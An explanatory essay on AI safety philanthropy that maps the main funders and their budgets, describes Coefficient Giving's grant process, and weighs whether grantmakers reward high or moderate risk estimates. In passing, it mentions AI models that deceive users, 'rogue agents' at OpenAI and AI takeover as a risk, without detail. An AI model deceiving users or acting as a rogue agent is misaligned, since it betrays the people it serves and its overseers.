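# Whether AI safety grantmaking rewards high risk estimates or moderate, credible ones

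## Who funds AI safety and what a risk estimate is

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. Outside the AI companies, private donors pay for much of this work. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and that turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. A small group of private donors sustained the field in its early years.

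People who work on AI safety often put a number on the danger, such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe". People disagree about whether donors influence that number. Some critics say researchers voice alarm because funders pay for it. Others say the largest funders prefer measured claims and tractable projects, meaning ones where extra money or work can be expected to solve more of the problem. Still others say the number hardly affects who gets money, because funders choose based on the projects and the people.

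### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. It investigates and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Other donors matter more than they used to. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that they gave over $200 million of the 2025 total.

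The other names that come up most often are these, with amounts from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) unless another source appears. (Manifund is itself a small funder, which runs an open platform for grants.)

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, after several recommenders have scored the applicants separately. It recommended about $34 million in 2025 and $63 million in its main 2026 round.
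- The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI and also makes grants, which came to $7.08 million in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until August 2026. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, as one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF*, and a new Transformative AI Fund has taken over most of its territory.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025.
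- The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a heading that Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, stretches over biosecurity, cybersecurity and the welfare of young people as well as the safety of AI models.
- Shareholders of AI companies are the newest group. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports, though most of that money is still to come.

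### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It also reports that, as of September 2026, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The speed seems to have surprised even Coefficient, since Berger had warned in a March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

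Several other totals are in circulation, and it is easy to mix them up:

| What the total counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team only | $46m | $157m | | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
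| Public database, Navigating Transformative AI Fund | | $324m | $241m so far | Manifund |
| All causes | | over $1bn | about $2bn expected | Coefficient Giving; TNW |

The $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion figures exclude biosecurity, and Coefficient does not state whether they include its AI policy grants. They are also commitments, and some of the larger grants run for two or three years, so grantees probably receive less cash in a given year. That may explain why the 2026 figures are inconsistent. Berger told an interviewer that Coefficient would give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, which leaves too little for $1 billion of AI commitments, biosecurity and everything else.

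Manifund points out that the public database omits some very large grants, so anyone who uses it to test claims about who gets funded will underestimate what the best-funded groups received.

Manifund's estimates for every funder in its table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient supplies roughly 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Only the rough proportions are reliable, because many of the inputs are best guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. In 2025, a claim about what "funders" reward was mostly a claim about Coefficient and its main donor, Moskovitz. That is becoming less true, although Moskovitz also put $29 million into SFF's 2026 round.

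### How a grant gets made

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages for a typical grant. For example, a small group might seek a grant to test whether AI models deceive their users.

Coefficient usually approaches the group, rather than waiting for it to apply. An employee called the grant investigator notices the group, arranges a conversation, and writes up the idea for senior colleagues. The group's view of the risk could matter even before that conversation. An investigator who has read its leader's prediction of human extinction may be drawn to the group or put off by it, and if the investigator doesn't arrange a conversation, the group will never know. In open calls for proposals, the applicant makes the first move. One such call, Project Tailwind, automatically filters out submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI, but an applicant can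 pass that filter without stating any probability.

If senior staff agree, the full investigation begins. It typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. The investigator asks what work the group plans, why it would have an impact, what could go wrong, how much money the group wants, and what it would do with more or less. Coefficient's published list of topics doesn't include the probability of catastrophe, but it could easily come up under impact, since a group that wants to study deceptive models has to explain what happens if nobody studies them.

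The investigator then writes the case for the approvers, who normally decide within a week or two and need nothing further from the group. So they know the group's own risk estimate only if the investigator passes it on or they have seen it in the leader's public statements. Until recently, this stage involved a manager and senior leadership. Under the faster rules that Coefficient Giving described in September 2026, a typical grant needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. Those two people's preferences now matter more than they did, whether they favor high estimates or moderate ones.

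Coefficient then sends its recommendation for formal approval to Good Ventures or another funder, which carries out legal checks and releases the money. Over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage have received funding, so a donor that dislikes a certain kind of grantee has to tell the recommender earlier what it won't fund. The last stage is follow-up, often a call every six months, and then perhaps a renewal. A renewal investigation concentrates on progress since the previous grant, but by then the grantee's leader may have spent two years giving interviews, and the investigator may have heard them.

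Stated risk estimates could affect grants at these points, but none of this shows that they do. Most of these points are conversations and internal memos that outsiders never see, so evidence of an effect has to come from the resulting grants.

### What a risk estimate is

A risk estimate is a stated probability of an AI catastrophe. It is meaningful only with the outcome, date and conditions it refers to.

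Many public estimates of AI risk leave out at least one of the outcome, the date and the condition. The outcome might be human extinction, permanent disempowerment (people survive but no longer control their future), or a lesser disaster that kills a large number of people. The date might be 2030 or 2100. The condition might be that someone builds AI more capable than people, or that governments do nothing to slow its development.

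Here is a made-up case that shows how much this matters. Two researchers, Ana and Ben, hold exactly the same beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all work early enough for the outcome to be settled by 2050.
- There are even odds that governments will slow its development substantially.
- If such AI arrives without a slowdown, the chance that humanity permanently loses control is 40%. With a slowdown it is 10%.
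- In half of the cases where humanity loses control, everyone dies by 2050.

Two people with the same beliefs about AI can give different risk estimates if they are estimating different things. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is an 80% chance that the AI arrives by 2050, and a 50% chance that somebody slows it down if it does. They put the chance of losing control at 40% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and they think loss of control would lead to extinction half the time. Ana tells a journalist that the risk is 40%, meaning the chance of losing control if the AI arrives and nobody slows it down. Ben says 10%, meaning the overall chance of extinction by 2050. He calculates the chance of losing control as 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20, then halves it. In a newspaper, Ana would appear four times as worried as Ben.

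Ben's 10% is his inside view, meaning the estimate his own reasoning implies. His all-things-considered view also takes into account other people's opinions and base rates. If the colleagues he trusts average 2%, and he gives their opinion the same weight as his own, his all-things-considered view is 6%. Both numbers are honest answers to "what do you think the risk is?", so a researcher who gives the inside view to friends and the all-things-considered view to a funder could look as if they were changing their estimate to get money.

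Two people who both say 10% may disagree widely about the risk, if one means extinction by 2030 and the other means any loss of control this century. Small gaps between published estimates are therefore almost no evidence of who is more alarmed. A gap between 5% and 90% is more informative, because differences in wording are less likely to explain all of it.

### How soon is a separate question

An estimate of when powerful AI will arrive is different from an estimate of how dangerous it will be, though people often conflate them. A person can expect it in two years and think it will almost certainly go well, or expect it in 2060 and think it will probably kill everyone. The two are related, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

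The distinction matters because the best-known early estimate from the largest funder is about timing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the organisation also thought the most likely outcomes were positive, but it still funded safety work.

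Coefficient Giving gives a similar explanation for its recent surge in grants. It says the work is urgent because transformative AI may come sooner than many experts expected, and because the field should be ready to use a wave of new philanthropic money. It does not cite a higher probability of catastrophe. Berger also emphasizes timelines in his letter. He writes that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, and that he was struck by how much better people with short timelines had predicted events than he had. If Coefficient does reward a kind of forecast, it seems more likely to reward short timelines than high estimates of risk, though a critic could fairly reply that short timelines are alarming too.

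### Entry threshold and graded reward

The entry threshold is the lowest risk estimate at which a funder will support AI safety work. It must be above zero, but Open Philanthropy's early position suggests that it can be fairly low, since the organisation started funding while expecting a good outcome. Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A funder can do this without believing that those risks are likely, as long as it believes they are real and worth spending money on.

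A graded reward means that a grantee already above the entry threshold would get more money by stating a higher (or lower) risk estimate. It differs from the threshold, which concerns what the funder believes rather than what the grantee states.

All three views can accept the threshold. They part ways over the reward.

If funders reward high risk estimates, a group whose leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 60% should raise more than one with similar staff and plans whose leaders put it at 10%. Researchers would then have a reason to shade their estimates upwards. If funders, or at least the largest one, reward moderate estimates, pessimistic organisations (those whose leaders publicly put the risk above 50% unless AI development changes course) should receive less than their record would predict, and researchers would be tempted to sound calmer than they are. If funders choose based on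 projects and people, the estimate should make little difference between groups that do the same sort of work equally well.

That last condition is hard to meet because somebody who expects disaster on the current course is more likely to campaign for a halt to AI development than to run tests for an AI company. When a group campaigning for a halt fails to get a grant, the funder may have objected to its risk estimate, to the campaign, or to neither. Tallinn, Coefficient and a member of the public with $50 to give may also reward different things.

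Berger and Oehlsen offer one piece of evidence that funders don't simply reward alarm. Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind two papers on biological weapons. One found that AI language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from the think tank RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The example shows that a group could receive funding and publish a reassuring result. But the funder chose it to illustrate its own open-mindedness, and the findings concern particular models, so it can't settle how an applicant's overall risk estimate affects a grant.

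The threshold also complicates the most common observation in favour of the first view, that people paid to work on AI safety sound more worried than other AI researchers. They would sound more worried even if no funder had ever rewarded a higher risk estimate, because funders who take the risk seriously hire and support people who share that concern, and others rarely apply. Campos and Schiff describe a field that grew up in close contact with its major donors and shares much of their culture, which makes this sorting more likely. Comparing funded and unfunded people therefore can't distinguish between the three views, though comparing groups that already have funding comes closer.

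## The case that alarm is rewarded

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, thinks Americans distrust AI because rich donors paid to frighten them. In November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of nonprofits funded with about $1 billion from a few billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who traces the funding of organisations working on existential risk from AI. Her map of them has hundreds of entries. She argues that much of the money comes from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She therefore considers the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

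Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money", but the poll is weak evidence for that because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible), told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the donors also spent the past decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying mainly to persuade elite institutions rather than the public, and have only recently turned to videos for a mass audience.

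Open Philanthropy replied to Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks. That responds to the charge of spreading gloom. The critics' more interesting argument is about how the money affects its recipients.

### How alarm could pay without anyone lying

The argument works best if every researcher is sincere:

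1. Donors pay for work against an AI catastrophe only if they believe one could happen. If nobody believed it, there would be no field.
2. Without the field, there would be no salaries for the people in it.
3. Donors learn about the danger partly from the people they fund, so those people can influence how large the field becomes.
4. A researcher who decides that the danger is negligible tends to leave, or never applies. An organisation that convinces donors its work is urgent hires more people, and one that doesn't may close.
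5. After ten years or so, most of the people and organisations still there are ones that sound the alarm, even if none of them ever shaded an estimate to get a grant.

Some critics allege that the warnings are a sales pitch. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". The selection argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone being that cynical.

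The argument's first two steps only restate the entry threshold, and they apply to any field organised around a problem. Oncologists would lose their jobs if cancer disappeared, but that isn't evidence about how common cancer is. Adelstein similarly says that a risk can't be dismissed just because wealthy people agree it is serious.

The threshold is also low. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original case for funding AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". So the selection argument explains why few people in the field put the risk at one in a million, but it is much less clear that it explains why someone who puts it at 60% would do better than someone who puts it at 10%. For that, step 4 would have to mean that each increase in alarm brings in more money.

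### The fellows in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the most detailed reporting on what the money paid for. It concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. By autumn 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were at work. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a fellow handling AI or biosecurity.

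In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the wording, and both organisations told Politico that they do not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

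Even on the least charitable reading, that document set only a minimum requirement, an interest in catastrophic risks. A candidate who thought such a catastrophe unlikely but worth preparing for would have met it as easily as one who expected to die in one.

The larger grants show a similar pattern. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Both are think tanks with ordinary policy researchers on staff, and RAND later published the reassuring result on biological weapons described earlier. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organization funds many AI policy groups that "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks".

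The critics whom Politico interviewed worried mostly about which AI risks would get attention, not about whether funders rewarded high estimates. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect the harms AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. I think the reporting supports this part of the case best, because someone who studied biased hiring software had much less to gain from this money than someone who studied engineered pandemics. But favoring one subject over another doesn't imply that, within the favored subject, the money went to the people with the highest estimates.

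### Adding up the money

The critics' totals have grown quickly. Weiss-Blatt's early summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. She later raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion because they had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, as she explained in a post saved on the bookmarks page *Test Information Space*. That $665 million was a cryptocurrency gift from Buterin, so the correction added money one organisation had received to money that others had given away. In October 2026 her total reached $2.879 billion:

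| Funder | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $2,034m | 70.7% |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2m | 16.9% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216m | 7.5% |
| Macroscopic | $112.4m | 3.9% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30m | 1.0% |

Researchers haven't yet spent all of this money. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding across 2024 and 2025, so a figure above $2 billion almost certainly depends on funding from 2026. Many of that year's grants cover future work. For example, Coefficient recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research. If the figure also uses Coefficient's forecast of over $1 billion for all of 2026, part of it is a projection.

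The Future of Life Institute's share, $486.2 million, is harder to interpret. At the pace of its 2025 grants, the institute would need almost seventy years to give that much away. Most of it must be something other than ordinary grants, such as transfers to affiliated organisations, spending on the institute's own campaigns, or a few unusually large gifts in earlier years. Money transferred to an affiliate doesn't pay anyone's salary until the affiliate spends it.

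The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $216 million is probably the figure closest to actual spending, since donors pay out after the recommenders have chosen. Some of it may still be counted twice, because Moskovitz is now one of those donors. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds many kinds of science and doesn't fit well in a list of doomers, but its share is too small to matter.

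The total supports the "top-down" part of Weiss-Blatt's case, because one funder, Coefficient, supplies about 71% of it, a share similar to that in Manifund's estimates for 2025. But the total can't show that funders reward alarm, because it would be the same if Coefficient had divided its money by lottery.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gives a much higher figure of $5.9 billion "deployed" by donors around Anthropic and effective altruism, plus another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The New York Post cited these figures as evidence that doomers had been spending a fortune. The technology blog Pixel Envy objected in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* that the Post's account was deceptive. It pointed out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with a conservative institute close to Trump, and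 that the Post quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning that a political committee backed by AI investors runs that group.

That is a fair complaint about motives, but the arithmetic is a bigger problem. Grants from Coefficient, which also gives to global health and farm animal welfare, make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, a $212 million share of a $276 million gift for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Buzzetti's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, went further and described the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". The group's own summary puts political giving at a little over $611 million, about a tenth as much. The $37.8 billion is mostly pledges by Anthropic's co-founders to give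 away shares, so it depends on the share price and on choices they haven't made yet.

### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient's explanation of its recent grants is better evidence for the critics than any of these totals. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking lists shorter timelines first among the reasons for giving more and giving faster. The grantmaker's forecast had moved because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience of using AI daily. So a belief about AI held within the funder helped to move hundreds of millions of dollars. The budget nearly tripled in a year, which is hard to imagine if the staff had come to expect powerful AI in 2060.

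Critics can also point out that the people who had been predicting early arrival were often grantees, or friends of grantees, and that Coefficient Giving now describes them as "looking increasingly correct". Their warnings helped to enlarge the field that employs them, which is step 3 of the argument above. However, an outsider could check most of the reasons given for the change, such as company revenue, and there is little wrong with forecasters gaining influence by being right.

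Critics also tend to leave out that Coefficient sped up its giving to global health at the same time. It first allocated $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, then raised this to $1 billion in July. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the acceleration mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's long-standing wish to spend faster. He adds that more donors are on the way, and that charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums. This budget rose by a larger factor than the AI budget, even though malaria did not become more alarming in 2026.

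Coefficient also explains its surge in AI grants by the last two reasons. Some of that increase would probably have happened without any change in timelines, though nobody outside the organisation can say how much.

A bigger budget also doesn't give more money to organisations with higher risk estimates. Suppose fifty organisations each receive 2% of the money. If a funder's sense of urgency raises the total from $351 million to $1 billion, each organisation goes from about $7 million to $20 million, whether its leader puts the risk at 5% or 90%. If one leader exaggerates the risk to increase the total, their organisation gets only 2% of the extra money, which is a weak reason to lie. The reason would be stronger for an organisation that expected a large share of the new money.

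How Coefficient divided the increase matters more. It says it still turns down many good proposals, is limited mainly by staff time, and gives generously when it believes in a team. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, to expand research on making AI systems do what people intend. Another $10 million went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. It explains both grants by describing the people and the work, and mentions no one's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But a funder would be unlikely to advertise it if alarm had helped, so this is only modest evidence against the idea that higher risk estimates attract more money.

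Funders could still reward greater alarm through their preferences about timelines. Coefficient now has a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. That team presumably favors projects that would produce results in 2028 over ones that need until 2040, and people who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to propose the faster projects. The team may also favor people who sound urgent. Coefficient's other AI teams spread their work across different timelines, which limits the effect.

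### The Anthropic stake

Another version of the charge concerns the donors' investments. Politico reported that Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In a September 2026 post, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) says that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and that the same foundation pays for much of the AI safety field. He names METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, among other organisations. Bass argues that this has produced a loop in which Anthropic's growth funds more warnings about AI and more of the evaluators who are supposed to deal with the danger. If he is right, warnings would increase whether or not AI was becoming more dangerous.

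The New York Times has confirmed part of this. It reported, in an article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 and that the stake would now be worth billions. Levine, who also speaks for the couple, told the newspaper they did this to avoid profiting personally, but he declined to name the nonprofit. Bass's exact valuation and his claim that Good Ventures holds the shares therefore remain unconfirmed.

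Moskovitz replies that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. In 2023 he promised that any returns would go back into their philanthropy. That promise is a good answer to anyone who accuses him of trying to get rich, but it does less to answer Bass, because giving the returns to charity could connect Anthropic's share price to the grant budget. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

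In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a stricter rule for its own investments. To keep its policy work credibly independent, it will give any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies directly to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The rule covers only equity received from then on, so it appears not to apply to the couple's earlier Anthropic stake.

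People in AI safety accept that the field depends on AI valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of money invested in AI. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that a crash would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when the case for checking them had grown stronger.

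Bass's further claim, that the stake makes grantees sound more alarmed, is much weaker. He writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but having donors with a stake in a company is not the same as working for it. METR would also gain very little if its reports raised the value of Anthropic's shares. And if the donors did choose grantees to protect the stake, they would have good reason to avoid the most alarmed groups, which want governments to stop Anthropic from building its next model. They would do better to fund people who describe AI as powerful and somewhat dangerous, but manageable with enough testing.

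## The case that moderate, credible claims are rewarded

Many pessimists think the largest funder already prefers people who describe AI as manageable. They usually attribute this to its concern for its reputation, not to the Anthropic stake. Suppose two groups want money to brief congressional staff. One director tells interviewers that everyone will die if the AI companies succeed. The other believes the same thing but says only that advanced AI carries serious risks. A funder has a reason to pick the second group if it wants officials to return its calls and expects journalists to link it to whatever its grantees say, and other applicants will see which group it funded.

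Grantmaking can reward moderate claims without anyone lying. A director might leave a high risk estimate out of a speech, find that the meeting goes better, and leave it out of the next grant proposal too. The selection argument for alarm mostly explains why the field exists, while this argument is about how funding varies with the estimate, with lower or vaguer estimates bringing in more money.

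### Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser

Yudkowsky says, as he does in his book with Nate Soares, that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), everyone dies. He says effective altruists tend to make a milder claim, that superintelligence might kill everyone, the chance is worryingly high, and the world isn't prepared. He seems to think the milder claim is largely shaped by what people can say "in polite company".

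Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, replied when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. He spoke only for himself because, he said, the organisation has no single view. His inside view since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone probably dies or is severely disempowered. In his all-things-considered view, he is more agnostic and hasn't consistently put the risk as high as "probably". He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood technology arriving in poorly understood circumstances, and much less because of social effects on what they say.

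Muehlhauser also wants people who agree with Yudkowsky to make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because he sees lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thinks public argument, though it may be necessary, is far from sufficient, and that its effect is limited while the evidence is unclear, AI has automated little of the economy and AI failures have killed few people. He credits most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice, AI companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips.

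His reply counts against the view that the funder can't tolerate alarm, because he runs its AI policy grantmaking and has said in public that his own reasoning points to probable catastrophe. His account of why he sounds milder than Yudkowsky is harder to check, because people can't easily tell how much social pressure has shaped their own opinions.

An all-things-considered view can also pass that pressure along, because it draws on other people's opinions. Suppose a grantmaker's own reasoning gives 70%, and trusted colleagues say 20%. Weighing the two equally gives 45%, just short of "probably". But if the colleagues believe 40% and say 20% because it sounds more sensible, the grantmaker should have ended up at 55%, and has understated the risk despite being completely honest.

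The milder statement Yudkowsky objects to still describes a worryingly high chance that everyone dies. So even if he is right about polite company, his complaint would show only that near-certainty is unwelcome. It wouldn't show that a researcher who says 5% does better than one who says 30%.

Some people in the discussion thought the pressure ran in the opposite direction. One suspected that some effective altruists privately think AI risk is nonsense but say, to be diplomatic, that there is a worrying chance of it. Another pointed out that sceptics might soften their views among effective altruists, while believers soften theirs among outsiders. If so, a director might sound more worried in a grant proposal than in a Senate office, and the public would hear a moderate view that the funder hadn't asked for.

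### What the people involved report

Matt Reardon, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and Ozzie Gooen argued on a forum for effective altruists about whether AI safety groups play down existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably permanent) to please that funder. Reardon thought a group could be 20–30% more explicit about the risks it cared about without seriously endangering its grant. Gooen answered that most nonprofit leaders feel insecure about money, because they fear having to fire people or hope to expand. He also thought the incentive didn't depend only on deliberate calculation, because people come to believe what suits their funding, leaders who fit the funder rise, and those with other goals get frustrated and leave.

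Reardon conceded that he had been too categorical, and that a franker group would be "on a shorter leash". He thought Open Philanthropy agreed with its grantees that preventing catastrophe was the ultimate goal, and that both played this down to win allies and influence. Gooen added that some groups don't trust Open Philanthropy or SFF to keep supporting them, so they court donors who care less about extinction. A group might therefore sound milder because it has too little money from AI safety funders.

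Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would never be a public relations risk or say weird or controversial things. He said the funder would never state this condition but would give less money to groups that didn't take the hint. Another critic reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. This critic expected the funder to reply that the messengers were too inexperienced, acknowledged that the trade-off was real, and thought the blocking had eased over time.

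Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says by contrast that he never felt any pressure from Open Philanthropy's AI staff to play down his concerns. He says that when he has heard people argue that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should have less influence, their main complaint was that its beliefs were wrong and its arguments unpersuasive, not that it was too open about the danger. Shlegeris wasn't especially diplomatic himself. In the same exchange, he said he generally favored AI pauses and called the Anthropic chief executive's view of the risk of an AI takeover indefensible.

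Both men have a stake in the question, since Lightcone lost its Open Philanthropy funding and Redwood has received one of Coefficient's larger grants. Their experiences are also compatible. If a funder preferred moderation, some people would lose their grants, and others would never notice a problem because their style already suited the funder.

Very little of this testimony is documented. Nobody in these exchanges produced a rejection letter that objected to a risk estimate, or drafts showing that an applicant had cut a paragraph about extinction from a proposal. Habryka described part of his account as speculation about behaviour that people have reason to hide. When another participant challenged him over what a former Open Philanthropy researcher had said about playing down concerns, he said he was about 75% confident that the statements existed in writing. He offered to look for them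 but did not quote them in the exchange.

One of his guesses, made with a lot of uncertainty, was that Redwood could no longer get Open Philanthropy money. Redwood later received a large grant from Coefficient. He may still have been right about the earlier period, since the budget and the rules have both changed, but the grant suggests that outsiders can easily misjudge what the funder will refuse.

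### Three ways moderation could pay

The best evidence of reputational caution comes from Moskovitz himself. A commenter guessed that he and Tuna had strong opinions about projects that might damage their public reputation or seem "weird". Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, although he thought such projects harmed the wider movement too. His example was research on whether AI systems might have minds, which he feared would make people think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". He was happy for other donors to fund such work.

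Reputation affects some grants, and Good Ventures has withdrawn from several areas. But Moskovitz's example concerned a subject rather than a risk estimate. A donor who worries about Terminator comparisons might well dislike a grantee who predicts extinction on television, but Moskovitz didn't say that.

Habryka suggests how this could work in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode about Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He claims that from about mid-2023 or early 2024, a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

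If Habryka is right, even a well-reasoned high estimate would hurt an applicant, because somebody would have to take time to explain it. It should mostly hurt people whom journalists quote. A little-known lab whose director privately puts the risk at 80% should do as well as one whose director says 8%, and famous pessimists should have had less trouble getting grants before 2023.

The funder's stated policy is evidence against a preference for moderate claims. Berger and Oehlsen say the funder aims to support experts who disagree with it and with one another, and that it considered its early grantees' disagreement about the nature of the risk a strength. Muehlhauser says it has funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work, including some who doubt that AI poses a global catastrophic risk. That is real tolerance, but a grantee who thinks AI is fairly safe is unlikely to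 embarrass anyone. A better test would be whether the funder supports grantees who are much more alarmed than it is and say so often.

Muehlhauser also says that several grantees regularly criticise leading AI companies in their official communications, though he thinks this happens too rarely. He posted examples from staff and grantees that a colleague had collected, then corrected the list because two of the people on it wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples are evidence that controversy doesn't always disqualify a group from funding. They are weaker evidence about risk estimates, because a group can criticise a company's security practices without predicting that everyone will die. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, but that it was risky to tell Anthropic it should stop.

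Applicants might also moderate their claims because they expect the funder to want that. If so, their proposals would be milder than what they say to friends, or their public language would become milder after they begin to depend on a grant. A researcher could look for the change in public language by comparing old and new versions of grantees' websites, though Gooen's point about other donors would make the result harder to interpret.

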